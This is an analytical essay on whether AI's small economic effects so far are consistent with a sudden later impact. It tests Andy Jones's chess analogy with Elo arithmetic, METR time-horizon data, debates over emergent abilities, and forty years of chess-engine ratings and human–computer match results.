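# Why AI's economic effects may stay small until it passes human experts: the argument from chess ratings

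## The argument and the objection it answers

According to the threshold argument, AI can improve steadily for years with little effect on output, productivity or employment while it remains worse than human experts at the work, and then have a large effect soon after it passes them. Proponents usually illustrate this with computer chess. Programs improved at a fairly even pace for decades, but they went from losing to beating top players in a much shorter time.

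The argument replies to the economic-impact objection, which says that if AI were as capable as its test scores suggest, it would already have large effects on output, productivity or employment. So far the effects look small. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists on the staff of the US Federal Reserve, reached this conclusion about both jobs and productivity in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. The objector infers that AI must be less capable than it looks.

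Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, raised the objection that if AI models could do what knowledge workers do, firms would willingly spend trillions of dollars a year on them, since those workers earn tens of trillions. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) estimated that AI companies' revenue was roughly ten thousand times too small because "the models are nowhere near as capable as human knowledge workers". That estimate is now dated. Carollo and colleagues report that by mid-2026 the companies that make the models accounted for a noticeable share of the US software industry's output.

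The usual answer to this reasoning is that new technology spreads slowly, which Patel calls "cope". Borrowing a point from the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, he observes that skilled and enterprising immigrants find a place in a new economy almost at once, and that an AI with the same abilities should do so faster. It could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes. An employer can't be sure how good a new hire will be, but could run another copy of an AI worker that had already proved itself. If such AI existed, firms would be adopting it quickly, so Patel counts slow adoption outside coding as further evidence that the abilities are missing. He grants that in coding the models are already worth their cost.

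Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, prefers to judge AI by growth in the whole economy. In February 2025 he told Patel, in *Satya Nadella*, that AI companies are doing "nonsensical benchmark hacking" when they announce they have reached artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do any intellectual work a person can). "The real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%," he said. He reasons that if technologists want to compare AI with the Industrial Revolution, they should show growth to match. Patel noted that in a world economy of about $100 trillion, 10% growth means an extra $10 trillion of output every year. The test is attractive because AI companies cannot grade themselves on it. Nadella is not pessimistic about AI, and he defended Microsoft's heavy spending on it in the same conversation.

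People who build the models have noticed the same gap, though they treat it more as a puzzle than as a refutation. In *The Second Half* (2025), Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, noted that AI had beaten world champions at chess and Go, outscored most people on the SAT and the bar exam, and earned gold-medal scores at the mathematics and informatics olympiads. Yao added, "But the world hasn't changed much, at least judged by economics and GDP." Yao calls this the utility problem and suspects it comes from how researchers set up tests. Tests usually run without a human involved, but a customer-service agent has to go back and forth with the customer. Researchers also treat the questions in a test as unrelated, whereas a software engineer gets better at the problems in a code base as she solves more of them.

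In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs SSI, told Patel that "the economic impact seems to be dramatically behind" the test results (*Ilya Sutskever*). He gave the example of a model that introduces a second bug when asked to fix the first, then brings back the first when asked to fix the second. One possible explanation, he said, is that companies choose training exercises with the tests in mind. He compared the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but goes on to have a worse career than a classmate who practised for 100. Sutskever still expects AI's economic impact to be very strong in the end.

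### The reply from chess

Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, presented the opposing view in *Horses*, a five-minute talk he gave at a small workshop in the summer of 2025 and published that December. The talk came before Patel's essay and was not a reply to it, and Jones spoke for himself rather than for Anthropic. He began with steam engines, which improved steadily for two centuries before machines replaced American horses within a few decades.

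Jones then turned to chess, where he said people began tracking the strength of computers in 1985. Over the next forty years, the computers improved by about 50 Elo points a year. In 2000 a human grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer, but ten years later the same grandmaster would lose 90% of them. Jones drew the same lesson as he had from the horses, that progress was steady but equivalence came suddenly.

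His third case was AI and his own job. The steady quantity here was the world's yearly spending on AI data centres, which he put at about 2% of US GDP and said had been doubling at a regular pace. Meanwhile, Claude took over most of the technical questions from new colleagues within about six months. Answering them had been a large part of his work. He ended by hoping that people would get as long to adjust as the horses had, but guessed that they would get much less.

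Two of the three steady quantities, an engine's efficiency and a chess program's rating, measure how good the machine is, while the third, spending on data centres, measures what goes into making one. To apply the chess comparison to AI, Jones's reader has to supply a scale of capability to use in place of the rating.

### Elo ratings and expected scores

An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, which takes its name from the physicist Arpad Elo. Players gain points when they score better than their rating predicted and lose points when they score worse. The prediction is an expected score: the average points per game a player should take from a given opponent, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth one half. If *d* is the player's rating minus the opponent's, the expected score is

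E = 1/(1 + 10^(-d/400))

The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, which is 382 points above the 2500 a player must reach to become a grandmaster. Dividing 382 by 400 gives 0.955, and 10 to the power of minus 0.955 is about 0.11, so E is 1/1.11, or 0.90. In 100 games against an opponent rated 2500, Carlsen should score about 90 points, perhaps from 85 wins, 10 draws and 5 losses.

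The chess rating formula gives a player's expected score from the difference between the two players' ratings, so a result can't be predicted from one player's rating alone. A player rated 1882 should do exactly as well against one rated 1500 as any other player with a 382-point lead. A rating of 3000 does not mean "twice as good" as 1500.

Jones's two percentages refer to games won and lost, but they can be treated as expected scores if draws are ignored. A computer that scores 10% against a grandmaster is rated 382 points below him, and one that scores 90% is rated 382 points above. The change Jones described therefore covers about 764 points, which at 50 points a year would take about fifteen years rather than ten.

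### Four premises and a conclusion

Jones's talk leaves most of its reasoning to the audience. Written out as an argument about the economy, it needs four premises:

1. AI's capability rises steadily on some scale.
2. Results against a fixed human standard stay flat for a long time, then swing within a narrow band of that scale.
3. A system's economic value on a task follows those results.
4. Enough tasks cross close enough together to move the whole economy.

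The conclusion is that small economic effects now do not show that later effects will be small.

The second premise needs the word "fixed" because an expected score depends only on the difference between two ratings. If human players had also gained 50 points a year, the computers could have improved forever without winning any more often. The swing is a crossing, the period in which a system goes from usually losing to usually winning against the human standard. Its length depends on which scores mark its start and end. Jones's crossing runs from a 10% score for the computer to a 90% score, and counting from 25% to 75% would give a much shorter one from the same record.

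The third premise moves the argument from chess to paid work. In chess, a program that nearly beats a grandmaster still scores zero. An assistant who is worse than an expert might likewise be worth nothing to an employer, or might be worth quite a lot. Which of these is true is a separate question from how fast the machines improve.

The fourth premise extends the argument from one task to all tasks. A task here is any unit of work that can be given to a person or a machine, and a job is a bundle of tasks. Suppose AI passed human experts abruptly at every task, but at times spread evenly over fifty years. Each group of workers would have a shock like the one Jones describes, but the national statistics would change gradually.

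Read literally, the conclusion only blocks the inference "AI has done little for the economy, so it will do little." For that, the four premises need only be plausible, since they only have to show a way the first half could be true and the second false. A forecast that large effects are coming requires that the premises be true and that AI reach the threshold. The premises do not establish when that would happen.

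### What "human level" can mean

People who say that AI has or has not reached human level may mean the level of the average worker, the skilled professional, or the best person alive. In chess, ratings measure the gaps between such standards. The rating formula predicts that an engine evenly matched with a 2500-rated grandmaster would score 10% against Carlsen at his peak. At Jones's rate of 50 points a year, the engine would need between seven and eight years to match him. A club player rated 1500 is a thousand points below the grandmaster, which adds another twenty years at the same pace. An observer who took the club player as the standard would have announced human-level chess decades before one who took the world champion.

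The differences are large in paid work too, though nobody has a rating list for it. Patel argues that because of them, people misjudge AI in both directions. Some people add almost nothing to knowledge work, while the best AI researchers are worth billions of dollars to a company like Meta. The top performers produce a disproportionate share of the value. All the running copies of an AI model, by contrast, are about equally able at any one time. So anyone who sees that a model matches the median person and multiplies by the number of copies will overestimate its value. By the same reasoning, he adds, once models match the top performers, "their impact might be quite explosive".

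The threshold argument as stated here uses the middle standard, under which a system reaches the human-expert threshold when it does a given task as well as a skilled professional whom an employer would pay to do it. The threshold does not measure cost, so a system could reach it and still be more expensive than the professional, or fall short of it and be so cheap that people use it anyway.

### Capability, adoption and economic effect

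Much of the disagreement about the objection comes from confusing capability, adoption and economic effect, which can change independently. Capability is what a system can do when given a task. Adoption is how many people and firms use it, and how heavily. Economic effect is the resulting change in output, productivity or employment. Carollo and colleagues, who examine adoption and effect separately, report that consumers and firms are taking up AI rapidly, but that most firms still use it lightly or not at all, and that the effects on the labour market and productivity are small.

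Commentators who agree that AI's economic effects are small explain them differently. Yao and Sutskever suspect that a high test score may overstate what a model can do in real work. Patel says that the models themselves are not capable enough. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, faults companies for using AI to cut costs when they should be building new things with it. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey, who remarks that "the economy has not played along", does not consider the technology weak. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, expects disappointing productivity growth because he thinks AI creates a bottleneck that earlier digital tools mostly avoided.

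The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas go furthest in separating capability from effect. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they accept that an explosion in capabilities is already happening. But they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and regard 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, which would already be massive. They deny that AI is like a million new workers entering the economy, which is close to the comparison Patel borrowed from Byrnes. If they are right, the objection fails at its first step, because very capable AI need not produce very large effects quickly. But their view doesn't support the threshold argument either. The first requirement they give for explosive growth is fast automation across the whole economy, which is very nearly the fourth premise.

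Despite his revenue argument, Patel also expects small effects followed by enormous ones. Writing for the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2025, he predicted "a huge discontinuity in the value of the models" once they can learn on the job as people do, an ability known as continual learning. He complained that current models lose what they have learnt about a user's preferences when the session ends. He still holds this view in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, where he compares a model that leaves itself notes between sessions to a line of beginners at the saxophone, each of whom gets one attempt and then writes advice for the next. He argues that the last beginner still cannot play, however good the notes become.

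Jones and Patel could therefore look at the same flat statistics and both expect a jump. Jones expects it because AI's ability has been rising steadily and will pass that of human experts. Patel expects it when researchers supply an ability that AI now lacks, and he thinks test scores can keep rising without bringing that day closer. He disputes the threshold argument's first premise and its choice of which scale to watch.

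## Why steady gains in rating produce an S-shaped record of results

Suppose a chess engine starts 800 points below a grandmaster and gains 50 points a year, while the grandmaster's rating stays the same. By the Elo formula, the engine's expected score is about 1% at the start. After 8 years it has closed half the gap, and its expected score is 9%. The two ratings are equal after 16 years, when the engine's expected score is 50%. That score then rises to 91% after 24 years and 99% after 32.

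The engine's rating rises by 400 points in every eight-year period, but its score rises by 8 percentage points in the first period, 41 in each of the next two and 8 in the last. On a graph, the scores form an S-shape, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Someone who extended a straight line from the first eight years would predict a score of 17% in year 16, about a third of the true figure.

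The odds behave more simply. Dividing the engine's expected score by its opponent's gives

E/(1 − E) = 10^(d/400)

and in this example the odds go from 1:100 to 1:10, 1:1, 10:1 and 100:1. They grow tenfold every eight years, so a person who tracked them could use the first two readings to predict the third. The swing is fast, but it needn't come as a surprise. The trouble is that early results carry so little information. An engine with an expected score of 1% will usually lose every game of a ten-game match, and so will an engine 500 points weaker.

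### How long a crossing takes

Taking logarithms turns the odds formula around, so that d = 400·log10(E/(1 − E)). If a crossing runs from an expected score of p to one of 1 − p, the engine starts 400·log10((1 − p)/p) points below the human and finishes the same distance above. It has to gain twice that many points, which takes

years = 800·log10((1 − p)/p) / yearly gain

The international chess federation, FIDE (2023), uses a conversion table instead of the formula. According to FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*, the formula closely approximates that table. Both versions appear below for an engine that gains 50 points a year.

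| Crossing | Points needed (formula) | Years (formula) | Years (FIDE's table) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% to 60% | 140 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 25% to 75% | 380 | 7.6 | 7.7 |
| 10% to 90% | 760 | 15.3 | 14.6 |
| 5% to 95% | 1,020 | 20.5 | 18.8 |
| 1% to 99% | 1,600 | 31.9 | 27.1 |

The two agree well except at the extremes, where few games are close enough to test either. But the chess statistician Jeff Sonas told the federation in *Sonas Final Report as of 11 JAN 2024* (2024) that its ratings were "too spread out" and that favourites were scoring less than their rating lead predicted. According to FIDE's *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025), the federation compressed the whole list in March 2024 so that results would match the table again. On the old ratings, a crossing in real games would therefore have taken more points than the formula gives.

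These figures make the chess crossing look less abrupt than the word "suddenly" suggests. The rise from 10% to 90% took fifteen years, more than a third of Jones's forty-year record. The threshold argument depends on the speed of improvement at least as much as on the S-shape. An engine that gained 200 points a year would make the same crossing in under four years.

### Checking Jones's figures

Jones allowed ten years for the computer to go from 10% to 90% against the grandmaster, which is too short at Jones's rate of 50 points a year. After ten years, the computer would be only 118 points ahead, with an expected score of about 66%. Going from 10% to 90% in that time would take a gain of about 76 points a year.

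Both of his claims could be roughly right if 50 points is an average over forty years and engines improved faster than that after 2000. Or the percentages may just be round numbers he used in a five-minute talk. Either way, the results still follow an S-shape, but the time engines took to go from mostly losing to mostly winning changes.

Draws make the mismatch worse, because Jones's percentages are win rates rather than expected scores. A score counts each draw as half a win, so a player who scores 50% may have won half the games and lost the rest, or drawn them all. *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, an article in a magazine of the American Statistical Association, gives the usual interpretation that a 400-point lead makes a player ten times as likely to win as to lose, which is true only if there are no draws. The formula predicts that the stronger player will score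 91% on average. Over 100 games, that could be 91 wins and 9 losses, or 82 wins and 18 draws, in which case the weaker player scores 9% without winning a game.

So a grandmaster who won 90 games in 100, drew 8 and lost 2 scored 94%. Reversing that result in ten years would take about 96 rating points a year. Counting only wins also understates the engine's strength when the two sides are about level. If equal players draw 60% of their games, an engine that has caught up wins only one game in five.

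### What the curve proves

Some of the S-shape comes from arithmetic. A score can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so an engine that goes from losing almost every game to winning almost every game must have a flat stretch at each end of its record. Ratings are also calculated from results, so a straight line in the ratings and an S-curve in the scores describe the same games, and neither explains the other.

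The Elo system describes each player with a single number, which might not have been enough to predict results. It is a logistic model, meaning that the logarithm of the odds depends only on the difference between the two players' numbers. If the model is right, a player's results against one opponent help predict results against another. Chess fits the model well enough for the ratings to be useful, despite the flaw Sonas found.

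But whether the engine's progress counts as steady depends on the scale. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, made this point in a comment on *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a post by the AI researcher Jacob Hilton. Ord prefers the Bradley–Terry model, an equivalent version of Elo in which the odds of winning are the ratio of the two players' raw strengths. He pictures each player putting tickets into a hat, with a single draw to decide the winner. On this scale, an engine that gains 50 Elo points a year adds a third to its tickets every year, and after 32 years it has ten thousand times as many as it started with.

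The same game results show steady progress on one scale and explosive progress on the other. This is a problem for the threshold argument's first premise, that capability rises steadily on some scale. Stretching the axis can make any record that only rises look like a straight line. The premise is informative only if its defender names the scale and shows that it predicts results, as Elo does in chess.

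### AI has no agreed rating scale

Most charts of AI progress show the percentage of questions that models get right on a benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions. If we treat the whole test as one opponent, going from 50% to 60% is worth about 70 Elo points, going from 80% to 90% is worth about 140, and going from 90% to 99% is worth more than 400. If a model gained ten percentage points every year, its rating growth would slow down and then speed up. If its rating rose steadily instead, its percentage score would trace an S, and observers might mistake the steep middle for a breakthrough and the flat end for a halt in progress.

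Converting the percentages doesn't remove the difficulty, because the result still depends on which questions the designers chose. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares benchmark scores to reflections in a funhouse mirror that stretches some parts of ability and squeezes others. Its main example is FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A gain of 20 percentage points might mean that a model became much better at mathematics, or that it learned one skill that let it solve 60 similar problems. The post criticizes Elo ratings less, since their units come from the game itself, but calls them "toy" metrics because they measure something people care about only indirectly.

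*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure can show whether AI is improving steadily or speeding up, because that requires a scale on which each extra unit is always the same amount of "better", as each degree Celsius is the same amount of "hotter". Elo comes close in chess, where being good is almost the same as being likely to win, but most work has no opponent. If one model outscores another on a coding test 999 times in 1,000, its odds of scoring higher are about a thousand to one, but it isn't a thousand times better at coding, since it may be only slightly better each time.

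Lewis says the fit is imperfect even in chess. Top engines so rarely make a losing mistake that they would keep drawing from the normal starting position, so organisers start their games from positions that favour one side. Results from these games may not measure quite the same skill as results from normal ones.

Combining many tests doesn't make the scale reliable either. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines about 50 benchmarks using nearly the same mathematics as Elo. Lewis objects that the index assumes scores on every benchmark follow a curve of the same basic shape. Test designers also write new benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time, so a change in the index's slope may reflect a change in the tests.

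Lewis settles on economic measures, such as what people will pay for a better model, as the least bad option. This is close to Nadella's position, but it is a difficulty for the threshold argument, because if Lewis is right, nobody can measure AI's capability well enough to call its rise steady.

Part of the argument still holds without a proper scale. Lewis accepts that test scores usually put models in the right order. If each generation is better than the last and the human standard stays fixed, models may eventually pass it, and results may change little until they are close. But predicting when they will pass it requires a proper scale. In chess, dividing the rating gap by the yearly gain gives the number of years remaining, but a ranking of models provides neither figure.

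### Task length as an opponent's rating

AI's closest equivalent to a chess rating may be the time horizon, a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a person. METR borrowed the method from the theory behind school testing, which estimates a pupil's ability and a question's difficulty together, but METR uses the time a person needs as a proxy for difficulty.

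In *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares this to a chess match between a model and a task. The task's rating is the logarithm of its length, and a model with the same rating "wins" half the time. Barak credits the analogy to Hilton, who had worked out why it might hold.

Hilton suggests that a longer task is more likely to contain one very hard part. Suppose a task's difficulty is the highest of *t* random numbers, where *t* is proportional to the task's length, and an AI model's performance is the highest of *m* random numbers from the same distribution, where *m* depends on its ability. The AI succeeds if its performance exceeds the task's difficulty. Each of the *m* + *t* numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the AI succeeds with probability *m*/(*m* + *t*). This is the Bradley–Terry model, with the AI and the task as the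 two players.

It predicts that doubling a task's length halves the odds of success, which corresponds to a slope of 1 in the equation METR fits to its data. Hilton checked this for the 14 models in that data and found slopes between 0.71 and 1.13, most of them a little under 1. Errors in timing the tasks could explain the shortfall, because they would flatten the slope.

The model also helps explain why an engine's rating might climb in a straight line. In experiments with the board game Hex, a program with twice its opponent's computing power won about two thirds of the games, a lead of 120 Elo points. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the rating rises by about 80 points a year. According to the discussion under Hilton's post, this is rather high for chess overall but similar to its fastest period. It is also close to the 76 points a year needed to match Jones's percentages.

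The same comparison gives a rough estimate of how long AI would take to go from a 10% success rate to 90% on a work task of fixed length. Barak assumes for simplicity that time horizons double every six months. On Hilton's model, each doubling adds 120 points, so AI gains about 240 points a year against the task. The rise would then take a little over three years, or about four if the slope is 0.8. The same rise in chess, at Jones's 50 points a year, takes fifteen years.

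This estimate uses a 50% success rate, which isn't the same as matching a human expert. METR's human times mostly come from successful attempts, so a model counted as "level" with a one-hour task still fails half the time at something a professional did in an hour. In Hilton's table, people's success also fell more slowly with task length than any model's did, with a human slope of 0.56. A model could therefore match people on short tasks and still be well behind on long ones.

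Ord (2025) proposed an alternative to Hilton's account in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* Under this proposal, an AI model has a fixed chance of failing during each minute the task would take a person, so its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a set amount. Ord has since withdrawn the idea in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because the risk of failure seems to fall as a task proceeds. Hilton also considers his own account incomplete, because it ignores the possibility that an AI model gets through the hardest part of a task and then fails at an easier one.

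The assumption that difficulty rises evenly with task length is a more serious problem for the chess comparison. *BRIDGE* (2026) treats difficulty as rising in a straight line with the logarithm of task length, and uses this relationship to predict how long people would take on tasks that nobody has timed. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the relationship on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. It was nearly straight overall, but between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

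Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly from the odds of success, without converting it into human time. Plotted by release date, these abilities rose almost exactly as METR's original chart does. This is decent support for the first premise for software tasks, because the scale is the same kind as Elo, so a straight line on it represents steady gains in ability. However, Nguyen and Fithian note that other researchers found that human time predicted AI success poorly on video-understanding tasks and on a broad range of economically relevant ones.

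### When a jump comes from the way of scoring

AI researchers have had their own dispute about smooth progress and sudden results. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) described abilities that were absent in small models and present in large ones, and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models' results.

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the scoring. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a digit or part of a word. If the answer to a sum has five tokens and earns credit only when all five are right, a model that gets each token right half the time scores 3%. At 80% per token it scores 33%, and at 95% it scores 77%, so steady improvement on each token looks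 like a sudden ability to do sums.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the GPT-3 family of models, using multiplication and addition problems. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, scores rose smoothly with model size instead of jumping. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, they found that even the small models scored above chance. They also reviewed the abilities that others had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, and found that more than 92% appeared under just two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing.

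*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that if a hidden score rises smoothly with a model's size, but the test reports only whether that score is above a pass mark, the reported result can jump from 0 to 1 even though the hidden score does not. The same thing happens in chess matches. Suppose the engine from the beginning of this section plays the grandmaster in eleven-game matches without draws. Between years 12 and 20, its score per game rises from 24% to 76%, but its chance of winning a match rises from about 3% to about 97%.

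Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine in *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* that some jumps remain even when ability is measured on a continuous scale. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites work by Du and colleagues, who found that certain abilities appear only once a model's average prediction error falls below a threshold, whichever measure of ability they used. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that scoring explains some of the reported jumps but not all.

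Smooth averages can also hide real jumps. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, followed individual tokens through more than 100 training runs. A model's error on a given token typically stayed level, dropped quickly and levelled off again. Because these drops came at different times for different tokens, the total error fell in a smooth curve. Such jumps would undermine the premise that capability rises steadily, but they would give little support to the view that AI's effects will stay small.

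The mirage finding helps the threshold argument more than it hurts it. Jones claimed only that the engines' results jumped, and Schaeffer and colleagues show how results can jump without a jump in underlying ability. Whether such a jump matters depends on whether a nearly correct answer has any value. A teacher might give partial credit for a wrong sum, but a bank would not. Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper, has argued that only the right answer counts in arithmetic, Quanta Magazine reports. Koyejo would give some credit for answering 376 when the sum is 378.

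## Chess engines against human players since the 1980s

Jones's figure of 50 Elo points a year almost exactly matches the longest record of engine strength. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) rated chess programs from 1984 until the end of 2023. Over those 39 years the top program's rating rose from 1631 to 3586, an average of 50 points a year. But the gains were uneven, and the ratings became harder to compare with those of human players as the programs grew stronger.

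### How SSDF made its list

SSDF was a club whose members tested chess programs at home on their own computers. In a 1995 FAQ, it described its normal test as a 20-game match in which each side had two hours for its first 40 moves. By the end of 1994, 132 testers had contributed more than 40,000 games. The club accepted no results from outsiders or from anyone with a commercial interest in computer chess. It calculated each program's rating with Elo's formulas, using the program's score and the average rating of its opponents.

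Only differences between Elo ratings matter, so games between programs could not show how strong the programs were compared with people. To put the list on a human scale, SSDF members played several hundred games between computers and people in serious tournaments and adjusted the whole list to fit the results. They used Swedish ratings, which SSDF thought were about 150 points lower than American ones. Because national rating systems differed, comparisons with a player's international rating are approximate.

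According to Chessprogramming Wiki's *SSDF* page, SSDF lowered the ratings on its list several times between 1985 and 1989, by about 180 points in all, and by another 100 in 2000. Without human games to correct it, then, the list overstated how strong programs were against people. SSDF knew that some programmers tuned their opening moves to beat particular rival programs. This may have contributed, because it could raise a program's rating without making it any better against a human.

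The wiki lists no correction after 2000. SSDF had already complained in 1995 that useful games against people were getting harder to arrange, and it considered matches between opponents more than 400 points apart meaningless. By July 2020 the top program, Stockfish 11, was rated 3558, and its opponents averaged 3354 (Sandin and Haworth, 2020, *The SSDF Rating List, 2020-07, in memoriam Tony Hedlund*). Those opponents had earned their ratings against slightly weaker engines, and so on back to the programs of the 1990s that had played people, with each step adding some error. If ratings kept rising faster than results against people justified, as they had before 2000, engines were gaining fewer than 50 points a year on the human scale.

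### Forty years of ratings

The table lists SSDF's top program at the end of each year and the highest rating any person had reached by then. Bobby Fischer held the human record first, followed by Garry Kasparov and then Magnus Carlsen.

| Year | Top program | Rating | Gain per year since previous row | Human record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 1631 | – | 2785 |
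| 1989 | Mephisto Portorose | 2027 | 79 | 2785 |
| 1995 | MChess Pro 5.0 | 2306 | 47 | 2815 |
| 2000 | Fritz 6.0 | 2607 | 60 | 2851 |
| 2005 | Shredder 9.0 | 2808 | 40 | 2851 |
| 2010 | Deep Rybka 3 | 3227 | 84 | 2851 |
| 2015 | Stockfish 6 | 3334 | 21 | 2882 |
| 2020 | Stockfish 12 | 3573 | 48 | 2882 |
| 2023 | Leela Chess Zero 0.26.3 | 3586 | 4 | 2882 |

The early rows appear to use the lower scale that SSDF adopted in 2000. In 1995, SSDF rated the program Genius 3.0 at 2440, well above the 2306 shown here for that year's leader.

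The record human rating rose by less than 100 points while the engines gained almost 2,000, so human players were close to the fixed standard that the threshold argument depends on. The engines' progress was fairly steady over decades but uneven over shorter periods. *Historic trends in chess AI*, by the research project AI Impacts, found no jump between 1984 and 2018 that was worth ten or more years of normal progress. That test is lenient, since such a jump would be about 500 points. Over periods of about five years, the average gain ranged from 21 to 84 points a year. Someone who knew the long-run average could have predicted the engines' rating twenty years ahead fairly well, but might have been badly wrong about the next five.

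Some of the unevenness came from SSDF's choice of computers. SSDF estimated that doubling a computer's clock speed added about 70 points to a program's rating, but the club could only afford to change machines occasionally. From 2001 to 2007, its leading programs all ran on the same model of PC and gained about 38 points a year. When the club bought faster computers, the ratings reflected several years of hardware progress at once.

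This happened in 2008, when the top rating jumped by 303 points, about six years of average progress. A strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, entered the list at the same time as the new computers. ChessBase, a company that sells chess software and publishes chess news, reported a test that separates the effects of software and hardware. Deep Rybka 3 was 141 points stronger than the previous version of Rybka on the old PC, and it gained another 161 points on the new one. So a little under half of the jump came from better software. AI Impacts notes that Rybka's arrival also produced large jumps on two other rating lists, which had not changed their hardware.

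In *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, Boaz Barak describes a different irregularity, a long plateau from about 1997 to 2007 in otherwise linear growth in chess ratings. SSDF's ratings have no such plateau. Its top rating rose 517 points in those ten years, slightly more than the long-run average. A likely explanation is that Barak's chart includes Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat Kasparov in 1997. SSDF tested only machines that its members could own or borrow, and these took several more years to catch up with Deep Blue.

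SSDF's list did have shorter flat periods. The top rating rose by only 49 points between 2002 and 2005, just as programs were reaching the level of the world's best players, and then by 430 points in the next three years. An observer in 2005 could easily have concluded that programs had hit a ceiling at the level of the best humans. After 2008, the top rating gained almost nothing until 2013.

### Results against people

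Engine ratings are useful here only if they predict how engines do against people. Two tournament series provide yearly results. The AEGON tournaments, held in The Hague from 1986 to 1997, had equal numbers of people and computers, and every game was between a person and a computer. The Harvard Cup, played in Boston and New York, matched computers against grandmasters. The table shows the share of points the computers won.

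| Year | AEGON | Harvard Cup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1986 | 46% | – |
| 1987 | 49% | – |
| 1988 | 45% | – |
| 1989 | 29% | 16% |
| 1990 | 44% | – |
| 1991 | 38% | 25% |
| 1992 | 42% | 28% |
| 1993 | 51% | 25% |
| 1994 | 50% | 39% |
| 1995 | 54% | 35% |
| 1996 | 54% | – |
| 1997 | 51% | – |

The computers' scores at AEGON stayed near 50% even as the machines improved, in large part because their human opponents also got stronger. The Independent's *Chess* column reported in 1993 that the computers had outscored the humans for the first time, by 98½ points to 93½. Four years later, according to MIT News (1997), they won by only three points out of 300. SSDF's top rating rose by almost 600 points over the life of the tournament. The early events drew mostly local players and specialists in beating computers, while the later ones included masters and grandmasters.

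The Harvard Cup is a better test because the humans were grandmasters every year. The computers' score rose from 16% in 1989 to 35% in 1995, which the Elo formula converts to a gain of about 180 points, or 30 a year. The rating of SSDF's top program rose 47 points a year over the same period. However, the first Harvard Cup had only 16 games, so chance could explain the difference between the two rates.

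Even experts found the computers' progress hard to judge. Larry Kaufman, a strong player who had helped write one of the competing programs, predicted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Computers Move Closer To Checkmating Humans* that the 1995 cup "should be a close match", but the grandmasters won by 23½ points to 12½. Eighteen months later, most experts expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six against Deep Blue, according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, but he scored two and a half.

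David Levy's results show more clearly how computers overtook one strong player. In 1968 Levy, a Scottish player who became an international master (the title below grandmaster), bet that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 by defeating the strongest program of the day 3½–1½. In April 1984 he beat the reigning computer champion, Cray Blitz, 4–0, but in December 1989 he lost 0–4 to Deep Thought, a forerunner of Deep Blue. His score had fallen from 100% to 0% in less than six years, although two four-game matches are a very small sample. Kasparov, whose rating was about 450 points higher than Levy's had been in 1978, had beaten Deep Thought 2–0 two months earlier.

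The best players' own crossing came later and took longer:

| Year | Player | Engine | Engine's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1989 | Kasparov | Deep Thought | 0 out of 2 |
| 1996 | Kasparov | Deep Blue | 2 out of 6 |
| 1997 | Kasparov | Deep Blue | 3½ out of 6 |
| 2002 | Vladimir Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 4 out of 8 |
| 2003 | Kasparov | Deep Junior | 3 out of 6 |
| 2003 | Kasparov | X3D Fritz | 2 out of 4 |
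| 2005 | Michael Adams | Hydra | 5½ out of 6 |
| 2006 | Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 4 out of 6 |

Deep Blue's win over Kasparov in 1997 does not prove that it was the stronger player. If it had been 70 rating points weaker, with an expected score of 40%, and about half their games were draws, it would still have won a six-game match about one time in six. The three drawn matches of 2002 and 2003 are better evidence that engines and the best human players were then about level. In 2005 and 2006, engines scored 9½ out of 12, or 79%, and nobody has organised a major match on equal terms since.

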